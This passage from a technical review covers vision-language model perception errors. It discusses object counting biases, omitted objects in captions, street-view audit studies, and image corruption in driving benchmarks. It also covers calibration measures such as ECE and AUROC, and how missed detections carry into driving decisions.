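A model can also report pedestrians who do not exist. If it adds f of them per image on average, the expected count becomes the sum of the detection probabilities plus f. The model overcounts on average when f is larger than the expected number of people it misses, which is 4.2 on the busy street and 0.15 on the quiet one. With one invented pedestrian in every five images, the expected counts are 8.0 and 3.05, so the model undercounts the busy street and slightly overcounts the quiet one, while any error on an empty street is an overcount.

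The extra pedestrian may be a reflection in a shop window or, in a system with several cameras, a person counted twice where two views overlap.

Models may also be biased towards certain numbers. *CountVideoBench* (2026) cites research in which counts predicted from CLIP's image vectors concentrated on a few frequent values, whatever the objects were. A model with this bias reports too many objects when the true number is below a favoured value and too few when it is above. If training captions that give a number rarely describe crowds, the undercount would be largest on busy streets.

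### Objects that a model recognises but leaves out

When a model's description leaves out an object, a researcher has to ask about the object afterwards to find out whether the model failed to see it or just didn't mention it. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) did this in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, which compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025. They used 100 images from COCO and 100 film stills of complicated social situations, such as a nurse giving a laughing boy an injection. Twenty people described each image and fifty others voted for the best description. An object counted as relevant if it appeared in the winning description.

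When one of the five newer models left out a relevant object, Murlidaran and Eckstein asked it about the place where the object was, for example whether the person next to a wall had something in their hands. A "no" counted as a failure to detect the object. After a "yes", they asked for the object's name, and a wrong name counted as a recognition error. If the name was correct, the model had recognized the object but omitted it, which they call a scene understanding error.

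The four older models, which predate large multimodal models, made many errors of every kind on the film stills. On the COCO photographs, they left out objects they had recognised more often than they failed to detect or recognise objects. The newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none of these errors on either set. Their descriptions were about as close to the winning description as the best human describers' were.

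This is strong evidence that recent models grasp what is going on in a picture, but weak evidence of how well they list its contents. The models were told to write one sentence and to avoid objects that did not help to explain the scene. By that standard, "People are crossing a busy street" could be a flawless description of the junction, but it would be nearly useless to a street auditor because it leaves out the traffic light, the bus and the number of pedestrians.

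The follow-up questions may also have caused some misses to be counted as omissions, because asking about the person next to the wall shows the model where to look. For the older models, Murlidaran and Eckstein used an object detector's boxes instead of questions, so models from the start and end of the decade were not measured in quite the same way.

#### Evidence inside the model

Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGate*, looked for omitted objects by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B an image with no prompt and converting each patch's vector, in the later layers of the language model, into word probabilities. An object's score was the highest probability that any patch gave to its name. Among objects that the model's caption had not mentioned, the score separated visible ones from absent ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, which means that a visible object outscored an absent one in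 89% of random pairs.

The model therefore often had evidence for things it did not mention. Some of this evidence was usable. When the researchers made the well-supported words more likely during writing, the share of visible objects mentioned in the captions rose from 49.4% to 54.8%, but this recovered only about a tenth of the missing objects. The rest may have been objects the model did not detect, or objects whose names the method could not read from a single patch. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the complete method raised coverage only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

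### Longer captions and early stopping

Letting a model write more may not fix its omissions, and *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) shows why. Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that other researchers had trained further to hallucinate less. All five described the same 500 COCO images in detail.

| Model | Words per caption | Kinds of object named | Recall (%) | CHAIRᵢ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
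| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 3.2 | 80.5 | 14.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 2.2 | 68.4 | 3.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 | 2.1 | 65.1 | 3.9 |
| CSR | 75.1 | 2.2 | 66.0 | 5.5 |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 | 2.8 | 76.2 | 12.1 |

RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but included one fewer kind of object per image, so length is a poor measure of how much a caption covers.

Lee next changed when the models stopped writing. A language model ends its text by producing a special end token, and raising or lowering that token's score by a constant makes the text shorter or longer. Lee made the original model stop earlier until its recall was as low as that of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR. Across two sets of images, stopping earlier alone reproduced 58% to 86% of their improvement in CHAIRᵢ.

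Lee also made the same three versions write longer captions, but they regained only 2% to 9% of the recall they had lost. Between 94% and 96% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. One caption grew from 82 to 132 words and still named only people and a bicycle, while the original model had also found a handbag and a motorcycle in that photograph. Overall, the original model's captions included almost half of the objects that the three versions left out, so the underlying model could recognise these.

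The strongest models cover more when they write longer captions, but coverage grows more slowly than length. In *CapProbe*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 561 tokens per image, 2.5 times as many as GPT-5.5's 222, and its captions answered about 1.5 times as many of the questions. Counts, attributes and features of the camera view were among the details that all models covered worst. A person who needs the number of parked cars is better off asking for it than looking for it in a long description.

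Short captions lose even more. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests whether a second model can answer questions about an image from the caption alone. With short captions, it could not answer 74.2% of the questions about spatial relations in natural images, such as distances and orientations. Giving the captioning model a structured list of things to cover lowered both coverage and accuracy in 23 of 25 categories compared with long free-form captions, because models invented details to fill the list. An auditor who pastes a whole checklist into a prompt for a description runs the same risk.

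### Counting errors after detection

A model can detect every object and still report the wrong number. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models (2026)* examined a model whose training images contained at most 49 objects. A probe could read the number of objects from the visual encoder's output almost perfectly up to 120, but the model's written answers went wrong as soon as the true number reached 50. The language model had not learned to turn the encoder's information into the right word.

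This seems to contradict earlier work, cited in *CountVideoBench*, in which CLIP could not match a photograph with the correct caption of the form "a photo of N objects", even for small N. Both findings can be true. An image vector may reflect the number of objects without being tied to the word for that number, since captions seldom require a model to learn the link.

Models count small numbers of objects more accurately than large ones. In the artificial images of *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), most models' counts were off by less than 10% of the true number when there were fewer than ten objects, but the errors grew steeply beyond thirty. Striped and chequered backgrounds increased the errors. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) used images with up to 20 objects of one to three types, and even the best model reached only modest accuracy. Models had particular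 trouble when several types appeared together, as pedestrians, cyclists and scooters do on a street. Neither paper's result shows whether the counts were too high or too low.

The way researchers record answers can also create an undercount. In *VisualOverload* (2025), a test with very crowded scenes, some models replied that there were "too many objects to count", and the benchmark scored such refusals as zero. Suppose ten street images contain 50 people each, and a model counts correctly in nine images but refuses to count in the tenth. The average is then 45 instead of 50, although the model never gave a wrong number. Excluding refusals doesn't fix the undercount if models refuse mostly on the busiest streets, because the average then covers mainly the quieter ones.

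### Shopfronts and pavements in SAGAI

*Streetscape Analysis with Generative AI (SAGAI)* (Perez and Fusco, 2025) used a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 to count shopfronts and estimate pavement width in Google Street View images from the outskirts of Nice and Vienna. A person checked a sample of the answers. The model was right about shopfronts in 77 of 120 images (64%) and about widths in 60 of 111 (54%).

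The shopfront errors ran largely towards overcounting. The sample contained 40 images for each possible answer:

| Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| No shopfront | 38 of 40 |
| One | 23 of 40 |
| Two or more | 16 of 40 |

At least 24 of the 43 errors were overcounts, because the model scored those images as "two or more" when they had fewer. It mistook advertising signs, parked delivery vehicles and rows of waste containers for shops. However, the sample does not show the net error for a whole district. If most streets have no shops, even a few shopfronts missed in the many images scored as zero could outweigh the overcounts.

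The model underestimated some pavement widths and overestimated others. It never reported more than 2 metres, even where the pavement was visibly wider, and it answered "0" for 11 sampled images that did have a pavement. But it also mistook strips of grass for pavement and sometimes gave a width where there was no pavement. Perez and Fusco report no average signed error, so their data show that the widths are inaccurate, but not that they are too low overall.

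Averaging, which has little to do with the model, makes these widths look even lower on the maps. Each point on the map is the average of four views, facing north, east, south and west. If a 2-metre pavement appears in two views and the other two give zero, the map shows 1 metre.

### UVLM: signed errors on 120 French streets

A later study, *UVLM* (Perez and Fusco, 2026), reports signed errors. It presents software that runs different VLMs with the same prompts, and tests it on 120 street photographs from the Nice and Lille areas. One expert supplied the correct answers. Eight models from the Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA families answered once directly and once after written reasoning, making 16 set-ups. The table gives the average size of the error for seven of them, with the bias in brackets. The bias is the average of the model's answer minus the expert's.

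| Set-up | Vehicles | Pedestrian entrances | Frontage length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, direct | 0.21 (−0.11) | 0.62 (−0.28) | 16.5 (+16.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reasoning | 0.25 (−0.20) | 0.77 (−0.42) | 5.8 (+0.1) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 0.28 (−0.21) | 0.88 (−0.67) | 10.5 (+7.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning | 0.47 (−0.43) | 1.24 (−0.59) | 9.0 (−6.2) |
| LLaVA Vicuna 7B, direct | 0.51 (−0.14) | 1.14 (−0.29) | 9.5 (−2.1) |
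| LLaMA3 LLaVA 8B, direct | 0.45 (−0.32) | 1.12 (+0.43) | 42.9 (+41.8) |
| LLaVA 34B, direct | 0.47 (−0.28) | 1.13 (+0.62) | 17.7 (−17.7) |

Vehicle counts were too low in 15 of the 16 set-ups. The exception, LLaVA 34B with reasoning, ran on only 25 images. Entrance counts were too low in 11 set-ups. Length estimates were too high in 10 and too low in 6, so these models do not simply favour small numbers. The pattern fits the pedestrian calculation, since missing a car behind another car lowers the vehicle count, while a length is not calculated by adding up detected objects.

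The two figures for each task also show how one-sided the errors were. If U is the average undercount per image and O the average overcount, the size of the error is U + O and the bias is O − U. For vehicles, U was 0.45 and O was 0.02 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reasoning, so almost all of its error came from undercounting. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B answering directly, U was 0.16 and O was 0.05. Its total error was less than half as large, but about three quarters of it still came from undercounting.

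Written reasoning helped when the task required measuring. It let Qwen2.5-VL-32B use parked cars as a scale, and the average error in length fell from 16.5 to 5.8 metres. On vehicles and entrances, the same model did slightly worse with reasoning.

### How errors combine in street quality indicators

In *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators*, Perez and Fusco (2026) applied these methods to 8,072 images covering about 10 square kilometres north-east of Nice. They classified a street as good for pedestrians if it had at least four entrances per 100 metres, a pavement in at least 75% of the images and some greenery. Only 10% of the street network, or 11 kilometres, met all three conditions. They relied on the scores from the 120 images and did not check the answers against new human labels.

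The indicators can have large errors despite those scores. Entrance density is a count from Qwen2.5-VL-32B divided by a length from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reasoning, and both were too low on average in the earlier test. For example, an 18-metre frontage with two entrances has a true density of 11.1 per 100 metres; 18 metres is roughly the average length that the published errors imply. The average errors would change these figures to 1.72 entrances on 11.8 metres, or 14.6 per 100 metres. This is about 30% too high because the length is underestimated by more than the count.

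The pavement indicator has the opposite weakness to a missed object. In the earlier test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised 90% of the pavements that were there, but it also reported one in 13 of the 19 images that had none (68%). If a share s of a street's frontages has a pavement, the expected share of "yes" answers is

0.90 × s + 0.68 × (1 − s)

At these rates, a street with pavement on only about 30% of its frontages would reach the 75% threshold. This calculation is uncertain because it rests on only nineteen images. Perez and Fusco did find poor provision on the hillsides, so the model may have recognised missing pavements there more often than in the test.

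### Greenery, litter and kerb ramps

The models also assessed greenery in the 120 French images, choosing among six numbered types rather than estimating a percentage of the view. The types combine three levels of greenery on the adjoining plots with the presence or absence of street trees. Only the odd-numbered types have street trees, so a model that is one number off is wrong about the trees, while a model that is two off is right about the trees but one level off on the plots.

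Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answering directly, chose the right type for 82 of 120 images. The averages Perez and Fusco report imply that it was one number off for 15 images and two off for the other 23. It therefore judged the presence of street trees correctly in 105 images, and most of its errors were about how green the gardens were. It judged presence more accurately than amount, as one would expect if recognising trees and estimating their extent are separate abilities. The study gives no signed error for this task, so it is unknown whether the model underestimated or overestimated greenery.

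Scores from specialised software also do not show whether estimates tend to be too low or too high. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies. In one, a system that outlines objects reached an IoU of 0.78 for cars but only 0.50 for trees, whose edges are harder to trace. An outline that covers exactly half of a tree and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, as does one that contains the whole tree and is twice as large. A purpose-built waste detector had a mean average precision of 33%. These figures describe boxes and outlines, and a chat model that writes "trees take up about a tenth of the view" can fail in other ways.

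None of the three studies by Perez and Fusco tested litter or kerb ramps. Both are small and often partly hidden, so undercounts are plausible, but that is an inference from how models perform on other small objects. Before using such counts, a city should have people label a sample of its own streets and calculate the model's signed error.

### FlowBench: counting marked objects

The models in these street studies are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of counting. A model sees an image with coloured dots on the objects and reads that one object moves by a certain distance. It then picks from four answers how many other objects on a list would be within a given distance of the moved object. The images show either real tabletops, filmed for robot research, or simulated rooms.

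| | Real tabletops (%) | Simulated rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 82.3 | 39.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 82.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 75.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.2 | 24.5 |
| Guessing | 25.1 | 25.0 |

On the tabletops, GPT-6 Astra beat people by almost 19 percentage points, so the blanket claim that VLMs cannot count is out of date. Part of the gap arose because participants found it unnatural to judge distances in centimetres from a single picture. People and models also answered different selections of the questions, and the human figure for the simulated rooms is based on very few answers, because participants gave only 120 across all eight types of question.

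In the simulated rooms, GPT-6 Astra did worse than people. Showing the proprietary models the scene after the move did not help them there, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in estimating distances in the rendered image. Models may have the same difficulty with questions about street scenes, such as how many people are within ten metres of the car.

Most street counts come out low because the model misses objects. The coloured dots remove this problem by showing the model where each object is, and there are few objects to count. In a street scene, a pedestrian 50 metres away has no dot. Even a model that counts marked objects perfectly would report an average of only 7.8 of the twelve people at the junction if it detected the distant ones half the time.

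## What degraded images do to answers and confidence

Fog, glare, motion blur and a dirty lens remove information from an image, so asking the same question before and after tests whether a model's answer is grounded in the image. Suppose a model reports that the cyclist in the junction photograph is riding left, and gives the same answer after fog has hidden the cyclist. The second answer then came from something other than the visible cyclist, such as the language prior or a hint in the question. This follows only if the fog actually hid the cyclist. Researchers can check by asking people the same question about the foggy photograph, or they can replace the photograph with a black image.

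### DriveBench: driving questions with a black image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did both. Their benchmark, DriveBench, tests twelve VLMs from 2024 or earlier on questions about nuScenes scenes. It has fifteen kinds of simulated damage, including fog, snow, water on the lens, a failed camera, motion blur and compression errors. It also has a text-only condition with black images.

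The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving. Each question has three options, so random guessing gives about 33%.

| Model | Undamaged image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
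| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People scored 93.3% on undamaged images and did much worse on damaged ones, so the damage did hide evidence. Most models' accuracy barely changed.

The questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates, so a model can guess that a vehicle in the middle of the front view is going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer whatever the image contained and scored 50%, so "going ahead" must be correct for about half of the questions. GPT-4o scored 59%, only 9 points better than always choosing that answer.

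Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 fell below the guessing rate, perhaps because they often declined to choose an option. Declining would be safer in a car than GPT-4o's steady 59%, although it looks worse in the table.

Open-ended answers stayed plausible too. GPT-3.5, grading for correctness, coherence and explanation, gave GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do 75.8 out of 100 with the images and 73.2 without them. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any road.

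The models could often recognise the damage when asked about it, but they seldom mentioned it unprompted. Qwen2-VL-7B identified the type of weather damage in 76.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 57.2%. When the question referred to fog, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points. Xie and colleagues found that such prompts made models more likely to reply that they could not tell, which the benchmark counts as an error.

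Xie and colleagues also had InternVL2 identify the damage in images and choose a matching image-restoration program. On damaged images, this raised the score of BEVFormer, a 3D object detector, from 30.6 to 35.4 out of 100. BEVFormer scored 51.7 on undamaged images.

### ObsDriveBench: real fog, rain, sleet and snow

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real bad weather from the K-Radar dataset, because simulated fog may not affect a model in the same way as real fog. The models received a camera image and lidar and radar measurements drawn as overhead maps. They answered about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, including how visible an object was to a given sensor (fully, partly or not at all), which sensor showed it best, where the danger was, whether a planned path was safe and what to do in poor visibility.

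| Model | Visibility (%) | Best sensor (%) | Danger (%) | Safe path (%) | Cautious action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 27.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 79.2 | 99.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 99.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models recognise the need for caution without understanding what is risky. The last column is only weak evidence that models recognise the need for caution. If slowing down is nearly always the right option, a model can choose it from the text alone, and the study did not test models with black images to rule this out. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, scored almost 100% on caution but did very badly on visibility.

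The effect of the weather itself is also unclear. Yan and colleagues write that most models were best at judging visibility in normal weather, but in their results this is true of only three of ten existing models. This count excludes an eleventh model, which has the same weather scores as Alpamayo-1.5, probably because of a copying error. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet. Each kind of weather has its own scenes and questions, so sleet did not necessarily make the task easier.

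Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage, because Yan and colleagues used it to revise the visibility labels that other models had drafted. Human reviewers then accepted 99.96% of the questions in this part of the benchmark.

### Calibration and AUROC

A wrong answer does less harm if the model's confidence is low, because a planner can then slow down or check another sensor. Researchers usually calculate confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, or ask the model to state it as a percentage.

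Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total number of answers. Lower is better.

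AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. At 50%, confidence does not help find errors.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
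|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 97% | 92% | 35 points | 100% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong. All of model B's answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 95% and the accuracy is 60%. Model B is far too confident, but a threshold of 95% would catch every error. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is 0.24 for model A and 0.34 for model B.

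A real model can fail on both counts. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about everyday images. Its average confidence was 99.9% but its accuracy was 55.6%, an ECE of 44.3 points. Its confidence barely varied, perhaps partly because the answers were so short.

Confidence can also be high because an answer is typical. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, therefore test whether it depends on the image. They measure the model's entropy H, which is low when one continuation is much more probable than the others. Then they hide the image patches that received the most attention and measure it again:

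score = H(full image) − α × [H(patches hidden) − H(full image)]

A higher score means a greater risk of error. With α = 2, an answer whose entropy rises from 0.2 to 1.0 when the patches disappear scores −1.4. If the entropy rises only to 0.25, the score is +0.1, because the model is nearly as certain without the evidence. On a test that includes images contradicting common knowledge, the score reached an AUROC of 77.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier method.

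### Four corruptions on four sets of driving questions

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured accuracy and confidence together. They chose five models small enough for use in a car, with about 10 billion parameters or fewer: the general models Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and the driving models DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo-1.5-10B. The questions came from four sets:

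- DrivingVQA: 1,000 multiple-choice questions from French driving-theory tests, each with one photograph.
- NuScenes-QA-mini: 1,117 questions about the presence, number, type and movement of objects in several camera views.
- STRIDE-QA Bench: 1,000 questions about distance and direction in successive frames from Tokyo. An answer is correct if the distance is within 25% and the direction within 10 degrees.
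- Open Spatial Reasoning: 50 multiple-choice questions about the three-dimensional layout of a single image.

Mammen and colleagues made four damaged versions of every image. Glare adds a bright spot at a random position. At the strongest setting, the glare formula turns everything within 270 pixels of the spot's centre pure white, erasing any evidence there. Fog blends the image with a cloudy white pattern at 40% to 80% opacity. Motion blur averages each pixel with its horizontal neighbours over a width of 15 to 34 pixels, and lens occlusion heavily blurs two to four elliptical areas.

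The table shows accuracy in per cent on the two sets where the contrast was clearest.

| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
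| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

On DrivingVQA, no corruption lowered any model's score by more than 2.2 points, a drop that could be chance with 1,000 questions. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 12.6 points.

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Under glare, its accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, while its ECE rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so its average confidence was 91.6% on clean images and 92.9% under glare. Its AUROC, which Mammen and colleagues calculated from the VAUQ score, fell from 67.0% to 60.0%, so the score still partly separated right from wrong answers, but less well.

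Accuracy alone can mislead. Under glare, DriveFusionQA-4B gained 1.1 points in accuracy and its ECE improved slightly, but its AUROC dropped from 61.6% to 54.9%. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 13 models and 19 corruptions. Mild damage could raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong to right answers. If ten right answers become wrong and eleven wrong ones become right, the number of right answers rises by only one, although 21 answers have changed.

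#### Why one question set was more sensitive

The images clearly helped GPT-4o answer DrivingVQA's questions, despite the steady scores on that benchmark. In *DrivingVQA*, Corbière, Roburin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove questions that did not need the image. GPT-4o scored 59.1% with the images and 33.1% without them, while random answers scored 19.8%. It could still exclude some options from the text.

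This may be because these questions depend on large features, such as the type of road or a nearby sign, that remain visible through moderate damage, or because small models get little from the images to begin with. In the tests by Corbière and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 33.5% with the images, about the same as GPT-4o without them. Mammen and colleagues did not run the five models with black images, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. They report 53.8% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so they must have selected or scored the questions differently, and the earlier guessing rate may not apply to their results.

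The questions in NuScenes-QA-mini are about particular objects, which a white spot can erase. One question in the full set is "What is the moving thing to the front left of the stopped bus?" But the questions also contain clues to their answers. *NuScenes-QA* (2023) reports that a model trained on the questions alone reached 53.4%, against 60.4% for the best model with camera and lidar data. For questions about whether something exists, the scores were 79.6% and 85.4%. The text-only model scored higher than any of Mammen's five did on clean images, although it had been trained for the task and chose from a fixed list of answers.

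The other two sets are less informative about corruption. On STRIDE-QA Bench, the models were right only 9% to 18% of the time on clean images, so their accuracy had little room to fall. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's AUROC there was 33.6%, so its wrong answers usually looked more reliable than its right ones. Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, so each one counts for 2 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 42% to 50% under glare amounts to four questions. Alpamayo's percentages are not multiples of 2, so its scores probably exclude some questions.

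### Visual Evidence Augmentation

Mammen and colleagues also tried to make the models use the remaining evidence better. Liu and colleagues had developed Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA) after finding that models often attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. VEA makes that region stand out and needs no further training:

1. Using about 100 images with marked evidence, find the tenth of the language model's layers whose attention best matches the marked regions. This is necessary only once per model.
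2. For a new question, average the attention that these layers give to each image patch.
3. Remove isolated peaks and smooth the result into a mask with a value e for every pixel, close to 1 where attention is high and close to 0 elsewhere.
4. Multiply each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5 × e and have the model answer again using the new image.

A pixel with e = 1 keeps its brightness and one with e = 0 loses half of it, so if the attention misses a cyclist, VEA makes the cyclist darker. VEA also cannot restore detail that glare has erased.

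In the original tests, which used text in photographs and documents, VEA raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.7 points across eight models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved the most, by 11.1 points, and by 16.4 points when 60% noise was added to the images. However, Liu and colleagues could not reliably extract LLaVA-NeXT's attention, so they made its masks with Qwen2.5-VL, and its gains therefore depended partly on a second model.

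The results on driving questions were mixed. The table shows the change in accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.2 | −0.2 | +6.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | +0.8 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.5 | −4.0 | +3.3 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.3 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +7.4 | +8.0 | −4.1 |

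Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points on NuScenes-QA-mini, and VEA recovered 5.4 of them. Alpamayo lost 4.1 points on STRIDE-QA Bench, a large drop for a model that started at 9.5%. Mammen and colleagues attribute the drop to VEA's lack of information about motion, which is central to many questions in *STRIDE-QA* (2025). This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved on the same questions.

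Alpamayo's gains are also hard to interpret. Its masks came from layers 0, 2, 4 and 13 of 36, but Liu and colleagues found that early layers of other models spread their attention widely or gave little of it to the image. On DrivingVQA, the listed settings allow answers of up to 512 tokens with VEA and 128 without it, so some of the improvement may come from fewer answers being cut off before they reached a conclusion. Alpamayo's accuracy rose on DrivingVQA, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse.

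VEA usually added less than a second per question, but on STRIDE-QA Bench it added about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B.

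## How a perception error carries into reasoning and decisions

A vision-language model that advises a driver has to extract facts from the image, draw an inference from them and recommend an action. At a junction, for example, it might detect a cyclist coming from the right, infer that the cyclist will cross the car's path and recommend waiting before turning. If the model misses the cyclist, it can reason correctly from the remaining facts and still recommend turning without waiting.

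### How detection and reasoning combine

Suppose a model detects a pedestrian in the car's path with a probability of d = 0.8. After a detection, it makes the right decision, to brake, with a probability of r = 0.95. After a miss, it still brakes with a probability of m = 0.1, perhaps because the car in front is slowing down. The probability of the right decision is

P = d × r + (1 − d) × m = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78

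The numbers are invented, but they show what different improvements would achieve:

| Change | Calculation | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 78% |
| Perfect reasoning after a detection | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 82% |
| Detection raised to 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 91% |
| More braking after a miss (m = 0.5) | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 86% |

Of the 22 wrong decisions in every 100, 18 follow a miss. Better detection helps most here because detection has the most room to improve. If the model instead detected 95% of pedestrians but decided correctly in only 80% of those cases, perfect detection would raise the share of correct decisions from 76.5% to 80%, while perfect reasoning would raise it to 95.5%. A developer therefore has to measure both detection and reasoning before choosing which to work on.

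The last row describes a car that slows down near every crossing, whether or not the model reports anyone there. This protects pedestrians the model misses, but the car also brakes when no one is there. Invented pedestrians also cause unnecessary braking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a pedestrian in the car's path, and the model detects 80 of them. If it also invents a pedestrian in 1% of the other 9,900 images, it raises 99 false alarms. A car that braked at every report would then brake more often for invented pedestrians than for real ones.

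### Why more frames help less than expected

A car's camera takes many images of the same pedestrian. If a model misses the person in one image, successive images usually share whatever caused the miss, such as dark clothing, a parked van or a resizing step that shrinks the person to a few pixels. For a model that misses the pedestrian in 20% of images, the probability of five misses in a row is therefore probably higher than the 0.03% (0.2⁵) it would be if the errors were independent.

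Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in every image and each of the other 90 in one image out of nine. The average miss rate per image is still 20%.

| Images | Still missed if errors are independent | Still missed if 10 people are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

With five images, the first model would make the right decision 95% of the time and the second 86.5%. Real errors are probably a mix of both kinds, since the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* sometimes failed questions they solved in other attempts.

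Later images contain new information because the pedestrian gets larger as the car approaches, but a later detection leaves less distance in which to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres to stop. It can therefore stop just in time if the model detects the pedestrian at 30 metres, but if detection comes at 20 metres, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

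A second model is not an independent check on the first. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from eight companies on 522 questions about photographs and videos. When at least five models got a question wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Two models from different companies may therefore overlook the same pedestrian.

### When an early mistake becomes a premise

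Once a model has missed a pedestrian and written "The crossing is empty", the rest of its answer builds on that sentence. Texts that begin this way seldom go on to mention a pedestrian on the crossing, so the language prior makes "The car can proceed" more likely. Researchers call it hallucination snowballing when a model repeats an early false statement or adds others that fit it. A missed object can start this process as easily as an invented one.

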